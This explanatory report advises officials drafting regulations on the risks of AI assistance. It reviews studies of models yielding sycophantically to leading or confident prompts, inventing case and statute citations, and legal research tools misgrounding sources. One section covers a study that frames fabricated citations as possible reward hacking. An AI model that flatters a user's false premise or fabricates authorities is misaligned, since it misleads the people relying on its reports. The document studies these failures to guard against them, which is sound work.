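Nudges tended to have a stronger effect the more certain they sounded, and commands were the most consistent trigger. When Llama 4 Scout compared two responses to a question, its score rose from 0.28 for a tentative command ("Consider that maybe it's A, will you?") to 1.83 for a confident one ("Consider that it's certainly A"). Nudges phrased as questions left the score near zero. Part of the effect may come from instruction-following, since "consider that" can be interpreted as an order to assume the claim. But nearly all drafting instructions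 are commands, so an official has little protection either way.

*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared questions with statements of the same claim, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. "I am convinced" raised sycophancy more than "I believe", which raised it more than "the user believes". But the topics, such as hobbies and relationships, had no factually correct answers, so the experiment cannot show how often a leading statement turns a right answer into a wrong one.

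Seo and colleagues tested models on about 42,000 questions that have short, checkable answers. They asked each question without a user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and phrased the opinions in 21 ways. Every model was most accurate when the user was right and least accurate when the user was wrong. The worst phrasing was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which cut average accuracy from 57% to 28% when X was wrong. This result probably overstates the danger of the word "we", because "X" is a correct answer to the literal question of what "we" think. Even so, an official who writes "we take the view that" on behalf of a ministry should expect the phrase to influence the model's answer.

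Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. It made little difference whether users claimed expertise themselves, said they would evaluate the response, or warned that it would be used in an important project. Telling a model that a regulation is important will therefore probably not make it object more often.

### Tests on legal questions

In *DLawBench*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as lawyers interviewing a client. Twenty-five legal experts prepared two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one with what the client believes and one with what the court found. Another model played the client and knew only the client's version. The model under test could ask questions for up to ten turns and then wrote a legal memo, which other models graded against the court's version. On average, about two-thirds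 of the facts in each case were in dispute.

The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. In a typical failure, a model accepted the client's theory of why a contract was invalid, asked questions that could only confirm it, and wrote a memo supporting it. The overall score does not measure sycophancy alone, since a model can also lose points by forgetting to ask about a deadline. But GPT-5.5 scored 0.934 for supporting its claims with what the client had said, and only 0.541 for resolving the legal issues. A memo can therefore reflect its instructions faithfully and still get the law wrong. Models did worse with clients who deferred to them or said little, and officials working outside their own field may well behave the same way.

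False premises can also come from an attachment. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how acts of European Union law repeal, extend or correct one another. They gave models the relevant texts and then subtly altered those texts, for example by changing the date an act took effect. Although the prompt allowed the models to disregard anything that seemed misleading, they tended to trust the altered texts over what they had learned in training. Larger models did so more, perhaps because they follow instructions better. In the ministry, an outdated guidance note pasted below the instructions could have the same effect.

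None of these legal tests includes the models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in the autumn of 2026. In the AISI study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were clearly less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, so the legal tests' figures may overstate the problem for current models. But the legal tests pose harder tasks than the everyday questions in the AISI study, and GPT-5.5 is newer than any model there.

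### One question asked three ways

The official can check an instruction by asking the same legal question in leading, neutral and reversed form. Suppose section 14 of the parent statute lets inspectors enter "any premises with a water supply" at reasonable times, and section 15 requires 48 hours' notice before they enter a dwelling. Most private wells are in gardens, and the statute does not say whether a garden is part of a dwelling. A model might respond as follows.

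| Form | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Explain why the ministry may inspect private wells without notice. | Section 14 gives a right of entry and does not mention notice. |
| Neutral | Does the attached statute require notice before the ministry inspects a private well? Quote the relevant provisions, and say so if the text does not settle the question. | Section 15 requires notice for dwellings, but the statute does not say whether a garden counts. |
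| Reversed | Explain why the ministry must give notice before it inspects a private well. | Section 15 requires 48 hours' notice. |

Each form of the question needs its own new conversation with the same attachments, because an earlier answer can influence the next one. Asking the neutral form twice also helps. If those two answers conflict, chance may also explain the differences between forms.

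Disagreement between the leading and reversed answers shows that the wording, and not only the statute, shaped the conclusions, but it does not show which conclusion is right. Both instructions ask for a one-sided case, so a model can follow both without being sycophantic, provided each answer mentions the obstacle to its own argument. Each answer's omissions are therefore more informative than its conclusion. Here the leading answer omits section 15 and the reversed answer omits section 14, which helps a lawyer see that the real issue is whether a garden is part of a dwelling. If the courts have never decided this, the memorandum should say so, and the ministry may prefer to write a notice period into the regulation.

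Agreement among the answers proves much less than disagreement, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. Suppose the ministry puts 100 legal questions to a model in all three forms. The model answers 70 correctly whatever the wording, follows the wording on 15, and reaches the same wrong conclusion each time on the other 15. Comparing the answers reveals the 15 questions on which wording decided the outcome. But the answers agree on the other 85 questions, and the model is wrong on 15 of those, or about 18%.

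Such shared errors can arise when an amendment is missing from both the training data and the attachments, because no rewording will get the model to mention it. They can also arise when the three forms share a false premise. All three instructions in the table assume that the ministry carries out the inspections. If the statute gives that power to municipalities, the official has reversed a different assumption and left the false one in place.

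### How well the remedies work

Neutral wording has the most direct support, from the difference between questions and statements in the AISI study. The wording also has to leave out opinions, because adding a wrong opinion lowered accuracy in the Seo study even though every prompt asked a question.

AISI also tested automating the rewording. One model turned the user's statement into a question, and a second model answered it without seeing the original. This reduced sycophancy more than asking a single model to do both steps, and both methods worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An official could reproduce the two-model version with two separate conversations, checking in between that the reworded question still covers what the ministry needs to know.

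Hiding the official's view may make the model less accurate, since models in the Seo study were most accurate when the user stated a correct opinion. But that gain matters little to an official who wants a check. The check is only useful when the official is wrong, because agreement with a correct view adds no new information. The model still needs facts such as the statute, the amendment and the location of the wells, and the official can attach these without revealing which answer the ministry would like.

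Attributing the view to someone else is a less dependable way to reduce sycophancy. In the AISI study, "The user believes" produced less sycophancy than "I believe", but in the Seo study, a wrong answer attributed to an unnamed expert was among the most misleading phrasings. A file name such as "Unannounced inspections, final" or earlier messages in the same conversation can also reveal the user's view.

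Asking models to consider the opposing case reduced sycophancy in tests by Bhalla and Gligorić. Before answering a yes-or-no debate question, the model had to identify which answer the user's wording suggested, work out what it would say if the wording had suggested the opposite, and then reason from general knowledge alone. With ten worked examples in the prompt, this brought most models' sycophancy scores close to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user's suggestion was most confident. In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. The plain instruction "Do not be sycophantic" made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

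The method does not always work. Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected and tended to answer against the user's suggestion, and Gemma 3 remained somewhat sycophantic. The models also had to end with a bare yes or no, which is very different from writing a legal memorandum, and an official who types "now argue the other side" is using a much cruder version of the method. That request can also plant a false premise. If the statute plainly requires notice, there may be no respectable argument to the contrary, and a model told to produce one may invent an authority. It is safer to ask whether a serious opposing argument exists and which provision supports it.

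The three-way comparison takes time, so the ministry should save it for premises that could make a rule invalid, such as the power to enter, the power to punish and the ceiling on fines. Once a lawyer has settled those, the ministry can simply tell the model what to draft. "Draft a section requiring 48 hours' notice before inspectors enter a garden" states a decision that the ministry has made and is entitled to make, so there is no reason for the model to dispute it.

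## Asking a model for facts and authorities

The official now asks the model for authorities to cite in the memorandum. One is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the 1932 British judgment on negligence that law students across the common-law world read. Another would be a rural water tribunal's decision, mentioned in perhaps two articles, that struck down a testing duty because the nearest laboratory was too far away. A model without a search tool will almost certainly cite the British judgment correctly, but for the tribunal decision it may well give a name, number and year that match no real decision.

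In a small test, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web, and each gave a different wrong title. One placed the work at Harvard in 2005 and another at MIT in 2007, but Kalai wrote it at Carnegie Mellon in 2001. All three titles sound right for a computer science dissertation, because a model can learn what such titles sound like from other dissertations.

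### From judging a statement to writing one

Kalai and colleagues explain such inventions by comparing writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. They show that a model that would be bad at judging statements must also write false ones.

They first turn the language model into a judge of whether statements are true. Let E be the set of plausible false statements, V the set of true ones, and |E| and |V| the number in each. The judge accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|. Half of the test statements are true, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are false, drawn at random from E.

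Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the false statements and wrongly rejects a share b of the true ones. Its misclassification rate is then (a + b)/2. Both kinds of mistake set a minimum for how often the model writes something false:

- There are a × |E| accepted false statements, and each has a probability above 1/|E|. The model therefore writes one of them with a probability of at least a.
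- The rejected true statements make up a share b of the training text, so a well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the threshold. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest is false.

Adding these together gives the bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling those probabilities could improve the model's predictions.

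Suppose the tribunal decision could have any of 1,000 numbers, and the model has learned the format but not the number. It gives each number a probability of 1/1,000. There are 999 wrong numbers, so the threshold is 1/999. Every number's probability is below that, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. Here a is 0 and b is 1, so the misclassification rate is 50%. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/999, or about 99.9%, which is close to the model's actual error rate of 999 in 1,000.

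For *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the model might give the correct citation a probability of 0.99 and spread the remaining 0.01 thinly over many wrong ones. The judge then makes no mistakes, and the bound requires no errors.

The argument applies to any model fitted closely to its training text, whether or not the model writes one token at a time. It assumes that the text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat some of them, so actual error rates can be higher than the bound.

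### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has failed to learn, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 are the only ones of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many similar facts do not appear at all.

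If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the text, not because models forget whatever they read only once.

The full theorem has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

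where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of examples. Suppose a model has read 100 million citations, 20 million of them to decisions cited nowhere else, and each question has at least 999 wrong answers. The bound is then 20% minus 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points, or about 18%, less δ. With only 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N is about 90 points, so the theorem would say nothing useful.

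The theorem covers arbitrary facts, and a legal citation is only partly arbitrary. The year narrows the volume number, and the court's name determines the abbreviation. A model can learn these regularities from other citations, so it can get the form of the citation to the tribunal's decision right without having learned anything about the decision itself.

### Why models guess instead of abstaining

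Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. They describe a simple program that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database of questions and answers or with a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a program is badly calibrated to ordinary text, so δ is large and the bound allows an error rate of zero. Later training can also make a language model less calibrated and more likely to abstain, by saying that it does not know or cannot answer.

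"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models still guess because developers try to do well on tests that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this grading, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

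p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score at three levels of p. Abstaining always scores 0.

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

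(The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

The preprint shows that common tests reward guessing, but it reports no training experiment, so it does not show how much less models would guess if the tests changed.

### How often models guess

The model-testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions that a model may decline to answer. According to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro Boast Best-in-Class Multimodal Reasoning*, the test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all attempts that were not correct, including refusals. On the first version of the test, the rate was 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and later models may have different rates.

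These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer, not among all questions. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 88%, it gets about 26 wrong and declines about 4.

A model with a higher rate can make fewer errors. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and half of the rest incorrectly, its rate is 50% and it gives 5 wrong answers. A model that answers only 40 correctly, with a rate of 10%, gives 6. The ministry also cannot use the rates to predict how many of its 40 citations will be false, since that depends on how many of them the model has learned. The rates do indicate how a model tends to respond when asked about something it has not learned, such as the tribunal decision.

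A strong model is not necessarily more likely to decline a question when it lacks the answer. Gemini 3 Pro had outstanding overall benchmark results but guessed far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 in such cases.

Some scoring has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm's overall index weights accuracy on these questions at 10% and a low hallucination rate at 5%. For a model that can answer half of the questions, an occasional guess then raises the index only if it is more likely to be right than wrong, equivalent to a threshold of about 0.5. But the index also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions with ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

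### What happens when the instruction asks for citations

An official needs sources for a memorandum, but asking a model for them can increase the number it invents. Naboulsi (2026) tested this in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* with 900 questions about American federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but rarely cited ones, and a third had no source, so any citation would be false. Naboulsi registered the predictions and analysis plan before querying any model.

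The main analysis covers 12 openly available models from three families, with 8 to 70 billion weights. Each family includes four versions, one from after pretraining and three from later points in training. Every model answered every question under four prompts. One was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one stated that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer and didn't mention sources. The table gives the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation.

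| Models | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining only | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| After later training | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 percentage points. Length does not explain the effect, since asking for citations produced 28.4 points more fabrication in the later models than asking for a long answer. Naboulsi corrected both figures after finding that the software had accepted some false citations as real. Under the original plan, they are 33.5 and 12.6 points, which is still substantial.

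The low figures for pretrained models do not show that these models are careful, since only 5% of the pretrained OLMo 2 model's responses contained any citation, compared with 76% for its final version. When Naboulsi added three more models, the rise in the later models hardly changed, but the difference between pretrained and later models fell to 41.5 points, partly because a pretrained Qwen model also invented more when asked for citations.

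Part of that rise occurs because models gave more citations when asked for them, and a response counts as fabricated if even one citation is false. In the larger set of models, adjusting for the number of citations reduced the odds ratio from 6.75 to 2.28 (a ratio of 1 would mean no effect). The total still matters to the ministry, because someone has to find every false citation in the memorandum, whatever caused it.

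Later training increased fabrication about as steeply for well-known sources as for real but obscure ones, contrary to one of Naboulsi's main predictions. Naboulsi expected the largest increase for obscure sources, because a model is unlikely to recall the citation and an invented one is hard to spot. Fabrication on questions about obscure sources rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% in the final models. The prediction failed again in a test with 15 models. Most of the increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage to which Yang and colleagues traced much of sycophancy.

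The study's title refers to reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. To test whether a grader that doesn't check sources would reward fabrication, Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on the surface features of citations. It preferred the final OLMo 2 model's responses to the pretrained model's 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time when both contained the same number of citations, so it was rewarding quantity. This makes reward hacking plausible, but trained models may also produce citations simply because they follow instructions to do so. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training.

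The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences. A language model with web search judged most of the citations, and Naboulsi, the only human annotator, checked a sample of its work. In that sample, the checking process caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it flagged were actually fabricated. The study also included no commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the 73.7% is not an estimate for the model the ministry would use.

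### Signs of invention inside the model

A model may contain information that could help it avoid some fabricated citations. Naboulsi trained a classifier on the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model as it wrote citations. Given one fabricated and one real citation, the classifier identified the fabricated one about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems specific to citations.

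Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly ten small open models favoured answering over abstaining just before they began to respond. This preference was usually weaker for questions with no available answer than for those with one, but the models still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers raised the preference for answering, and components in later layers lowered it, often by too little to reverse it. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small program to read these components, and it decided when to answer 12.2 points more accurately than the models did.

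Officials using a commercial service cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so when they read a confident sentence in the memorandum, they cannot tell whether that activity showed signs of doubt as the model wrote it.

### Case citations across eight generations of ChatGPT

*Who Checks the Citations?* by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) provides the best evidence on how commercial models' case citations have changed over time. They gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They wrote the requests by working backwards from real court filings that contained AI-generated fabrications. One request is for an objection to a magistrate judge's recommendation, and it includes the plaintiff's reasons and an instruction to cite relevant cases.

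The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which Liu and colleagues checked in CourtListener, a free database, and Westlaw, a commercial one. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

GPT-4o invented far fewer cases than GPT-3.5, even though it cited less famous ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations, while the median for GPT-4o was as low as 105. Obscurity may make a case harder for any given model to cite correctly, but it does not explain the differences between models, which also vary in how much they have learned and how likely they are to guess.

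Less famous cases can be better authorities, since a landmark judgment on negligence will rarely settle a dispute about water testing, but they are harder to check. Newer models also cite more cases per document. At GPT-5.1's error rate, a 40-citation memorandum would contain 2.6 false citations on average. Assuming independent errors, it would have a 93% chance of containing at least one, compared with 39% at GPT-4o's rate.

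These rates count only nonexistent cases and citations that pair one case's name with another's reference. They leave out real cases that do not support the point, so the full error rate is higher. But the requests came from filings that had already gone wrong, and ordinary requests may lead to fewer invented cases. GPT-5.1 is also a year old, so its rate may not apply to the models now in use.

### Statute sections that exist but do not apply

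On a Thai benchmark, current commercial models almost never invent statute sections, even without a search tool. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models to decide 500 real cases and cite the sections that applied. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections from memory, and all of them existed. Gemini 4 Argon invented one of the 3,692 it cited, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of theirs.

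Some other models did much worse. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, an open-weight model, invented 53% of the sections it cited. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, a commercial model with extra legal training, invented 11.1%, not much less than the 14.9% invented by the general model it came from. So a product labelled "legal" is not necessarily safe to use for citations.

These results are consistent with the ChatGPT experiment, because citing a section is a different task from citing a case. A code numbers its sections in sequence, so if it has 1,500 sections, a random number between 1 and 1,500 will nearly always match a real one. For a case, the parties' names, volume and page all have to match. Courts and textbooks also repeat the main sections of a code constantly, whereas most decisions get little attention. The harder part of citing a statute is getting the law right, and about 82% of the invented citations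 in the benchmark named a law that does not exist.

The ChatGPT experiment also ended with GPT-5.1, while the Thai benchmark includes models released in the autumn of 2026. The contrast could therefore come from better models, an easier task or both. Separating these explanations would require testing the same models on both tasks.

A model can cite a section that exists but is wrong for the case. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited with those the court had relied on, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match and falls when a model adds or misses sections. Answering from memory, the models from the large commercial providers scored 0.26 to 0.60. An added section is not always a mistake, since a court need not mention every relevant provision. But a missing section may be the one that decides the case, and an irrelevant one is a misgrounded citation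 that can't be caught by checking whether the section exists.

The count of invented citations leaves out ministerial regulations, because the benchmark's collection of statutes cannot be used to check whether they exist. A memorandum about a new regulation will often have to cite older ones, and the near-zero rates do not cover those citations.

### Asking so that gaps stay visible

An official who writes "support each point with two authorities" may be giving the model a false premise, that two authorities exist for each point. The official is also asking for more citations, which increased fabrication in Naboulsi's study. A better instruction is "cite an authority only if you are confident that it exists and supports the point, and otherwise write 'authority needed'". Anyone reading the draft can see that marker, whereas they would have to look up an invented judgment to discover that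 it doesn't exist.

Some evidence suggests that giving models permission to admit uncertainty changes their responses. When Naboulsi told models in the prompt that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of responses with any citation fell to 32%, from 68% under the neutral prompt. However, the models rarely stated outright that they did not know, so a response without a citation may still contain an unsupported claim.

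The official can also apply the penalty formula in reverse to work out how cautious the model should be. If a wrong citation wastes k times as much time as a right one saves, a citation is worth having only when its chance of being right exceeds k/(1 + k). Suppose a right citation saves half an hour and a wrong one takes an hour to replace. Then k is 2 and the threshold is 67%. If one wrong citation in ten escapes the check and later wastes 20 hours, the average time lost to a wrong citation rises to 2.9 hours, k to 5.8 and the threshold to about 85%. A model told to be "85% sure" may not be able to judge its own confidence that precisely, so the threshold is more useful for deciding which requests to make at all.

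By that standard, the official can reasonably ask the model for *Donoghue v Stevenson* from memory, though someone still has to look it up. For the tribunal decision, the official would be safer asking which kinds of tribunal hear disputes about water testing and what terms their decisions are likely to use, then searching a legal database. A poor answer would lead to a fruitless search, but it would not put a false citation in the memorandum.

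## Relying on search and legal research tools

The official uses a legal research tool to find the tribunal decision. The tool retrieves documents from a database of legal sources and gives them to the model, a method vendors usually call "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG. Because the model works from real documents, it rarely has to produce a citation from memory. But it can still cite a real source for a statement that the source does not support.

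### From query to answer

Suppose the official asks, "Can the ministry make owners pay for testing their wells?" A typical tool then goes through five steps:

1. It turns the question into a search query, often by converting it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It searches the database for documents with similar wording or meaning.
3. It ranks the results and keeps a handful.
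4. It places passages from them in the model's context window, along with the question.
5. The model writes an answer that links to the sources.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, documented many failures of this process in tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate American legal research. Some failures began with the search. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, one tool relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When they asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, the tool retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence. Finding the right source can require legal reasoning before the search begins.

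Ranking by similarity can also return overruled judgments, because they can match a question as closely as the judgments that overruled them. Lexis+ AI, the LexisNexis tool, described the rule in the Californian case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited as support the case that had overturned *Arturo D.* A foreign judgment on well testing could rank first in the ministry's search for the same reason.

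A model can misread a passage even when the search has retrieved the right one. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised the intellectual property of players in an online game, but the passage described an announcement by the company being sued. Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri ban on unauthorised camping as valid and cited the judgment that had struck it down.

These misgrounded citations are harder to notice than invented cases because each one leads to a real judgment, often on a related subject. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations in October 2026. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it did not support. These counts cover AI tools of all kinds, so they do not show how often research tools make this error.

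### The first independent test

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions about American law and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

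The researchers graded each answer by hand in two stages. They first marked it as correct, incorrect or a refusal. They then marked each correct answer as grounded if valid sources supported its main claims, misgrounded if the cited sources did not support them, or ungrounded if it cited nothing. They counted incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations, refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete, and correct, grounded answers as accurate. Another grader, who had not seen the original grades, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48.

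In the table, the fifth column is calculated from the rounded figures in the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% | 219 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | over 17% | about 45% | 175 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% | 350 |

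GPT-4, answering without a search tool, hallucinated more often than any of the three legal research tools. But when the Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The comparison may also have favoured the tools, because the researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge. In Naboulsi's later experiment, asking for citations increased fabrication.

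Westlaw's longer answers gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at its own error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination. By this rough estimate, length explains a little over half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

The tools also failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. A hallucination can have several causes, and the researchers had to infer them from the list of documents each tool displayed. Still, the distinction between retrieval and reasoning errors matters for checking, because a reader who sees that a tool found the right case may wrongly assume that it also described the case correctly.

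Sycophancy contributed to at most 6% of the hallucinations, and the tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. That is better than general models' results on leading questions would suggest. However, there were only 22 false-premise questions, and a refusal counted as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI instead of its Westlaw research tool. Ask Practical Law AI searches the company's guides and templates, not judgments and statutes. LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports the company's objection that this was the wrong product for the questions. The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times.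 It then gave them access, and the retest produced the 33% hallucination rate in the table. The Westlaw tool hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, though it also gave twice as many accurate answers.

LexisNexis objected that the researchers used a broader definition of hallucination than its own, and said its internal analysis had found a much lower rate. Its promise covered only "linked" citations, which open a real document in its database. By that standard, as Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would never hallucinate. A Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" was similarly narrow, because in the full quotation he was talking about made-up cases and statutes.

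The researchers chose difficult questions, so the 17% and 33% are not estimates for everyday legal work. The figures also no longer describe products on sale. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025 and that Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. But errors have continued. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), an American appeals court found false quotations attributed to real authorities in a brief prepared with CoCounsel.

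### Tests of newer tools

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested both companies' newer features for comparing the law of all 50 American states. The ministry might want a similar comparison of how other countries regulate private wells. The researchers asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from benefits. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, compared with the 50% that answering "yes" to every question would have scored.

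The two tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI found 91% of the laws in the answer key, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On the food stamp question, it cited real statutes about child support and about benefits paid in error. Lexis+ AI gave fewer false positives but found only 29% of the laws. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, half of its answers to 24 questions changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. An official may get better results by asking about a few countries at a time.

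The answer key, which government lawyers spent more than six months compiling, also contained mistakes. STARA, a research tool that some of the researchers helped build, gave 181 "yes" answers that contradicted the key, and 135 of them were right. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not fully regrade the commercial tools, but only 5 of the 47 disputed Westlaw AI answers they checked were right, so mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain most of Westlaw AI's errors.

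The results look much better in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, which covers three smaller legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and ChatGPT with web search. In July 2025, each product answered 200 research questions written by law firms. Lawyers who were not allowed to use generative AI answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored 6 points higher for the quality of their sources. Overall, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

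On this evidence, a general model with web search can answer legal questions about as accurately as a specialised tool, but its sources need closer checking. ChatGPT's sources were better only on questions that required the latest information, probably because some legal tools search only their own databases. The legal tools did worse on questions involving several jurisdictions, although there were only 14 such questions.

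The test also leaves out the two largest vendors, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, so the published scores may be better than those of the market as a whole. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer.

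The two tests cannot be compared directly because Vals AI gave partial credit for answers to varied questions, while Afane and colleagues scored yes-or-no answers about one complicated area of law. As Williams points out, legal AI changes faster than researchers can evaluate it, so each study only shows how particular tools did on particular tasks at one time. The ministry could run its own test by giving a tool 20 questions that its lawyers have already researched.

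### When the authority is missing

Sometimes the right authority is not among the search results, or does not exist. This is a particular risk with a new regulation, because the courts may never have considered the question. The tool usually still returns material on a related subject, and the model must recognise that it does not answer the question.

Demir tested this with 5,314 excerpts from American judgments. In each excerpt, a court cites an earlier case, but the description of that case's holding (what the court decided) is missing. The model chooses among five possible holdings or answers that none of them fits. For 1,670 of the excerpts, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case, so "none" was the right answer.

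Six generative models still picked a holding in those cases, from 38% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so 81% of the time. When the correct holding was available, the models wrongly answered "none" less than 8% of the time. Most of these models are small and cheap, and they ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. The test also covers only one way for an authority to be missing.

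Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the cases where none of the options was right, but it also rejected 26% of the correct holdings. Combining Gemini with a decision model worked better. In a test on 3,720 of the excerpts, Gemini alone chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time and needlessly sent 3.0% to a person for review. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model agreed, wrong choices fell to 9.4% and needless reviews rose to 12.7%.

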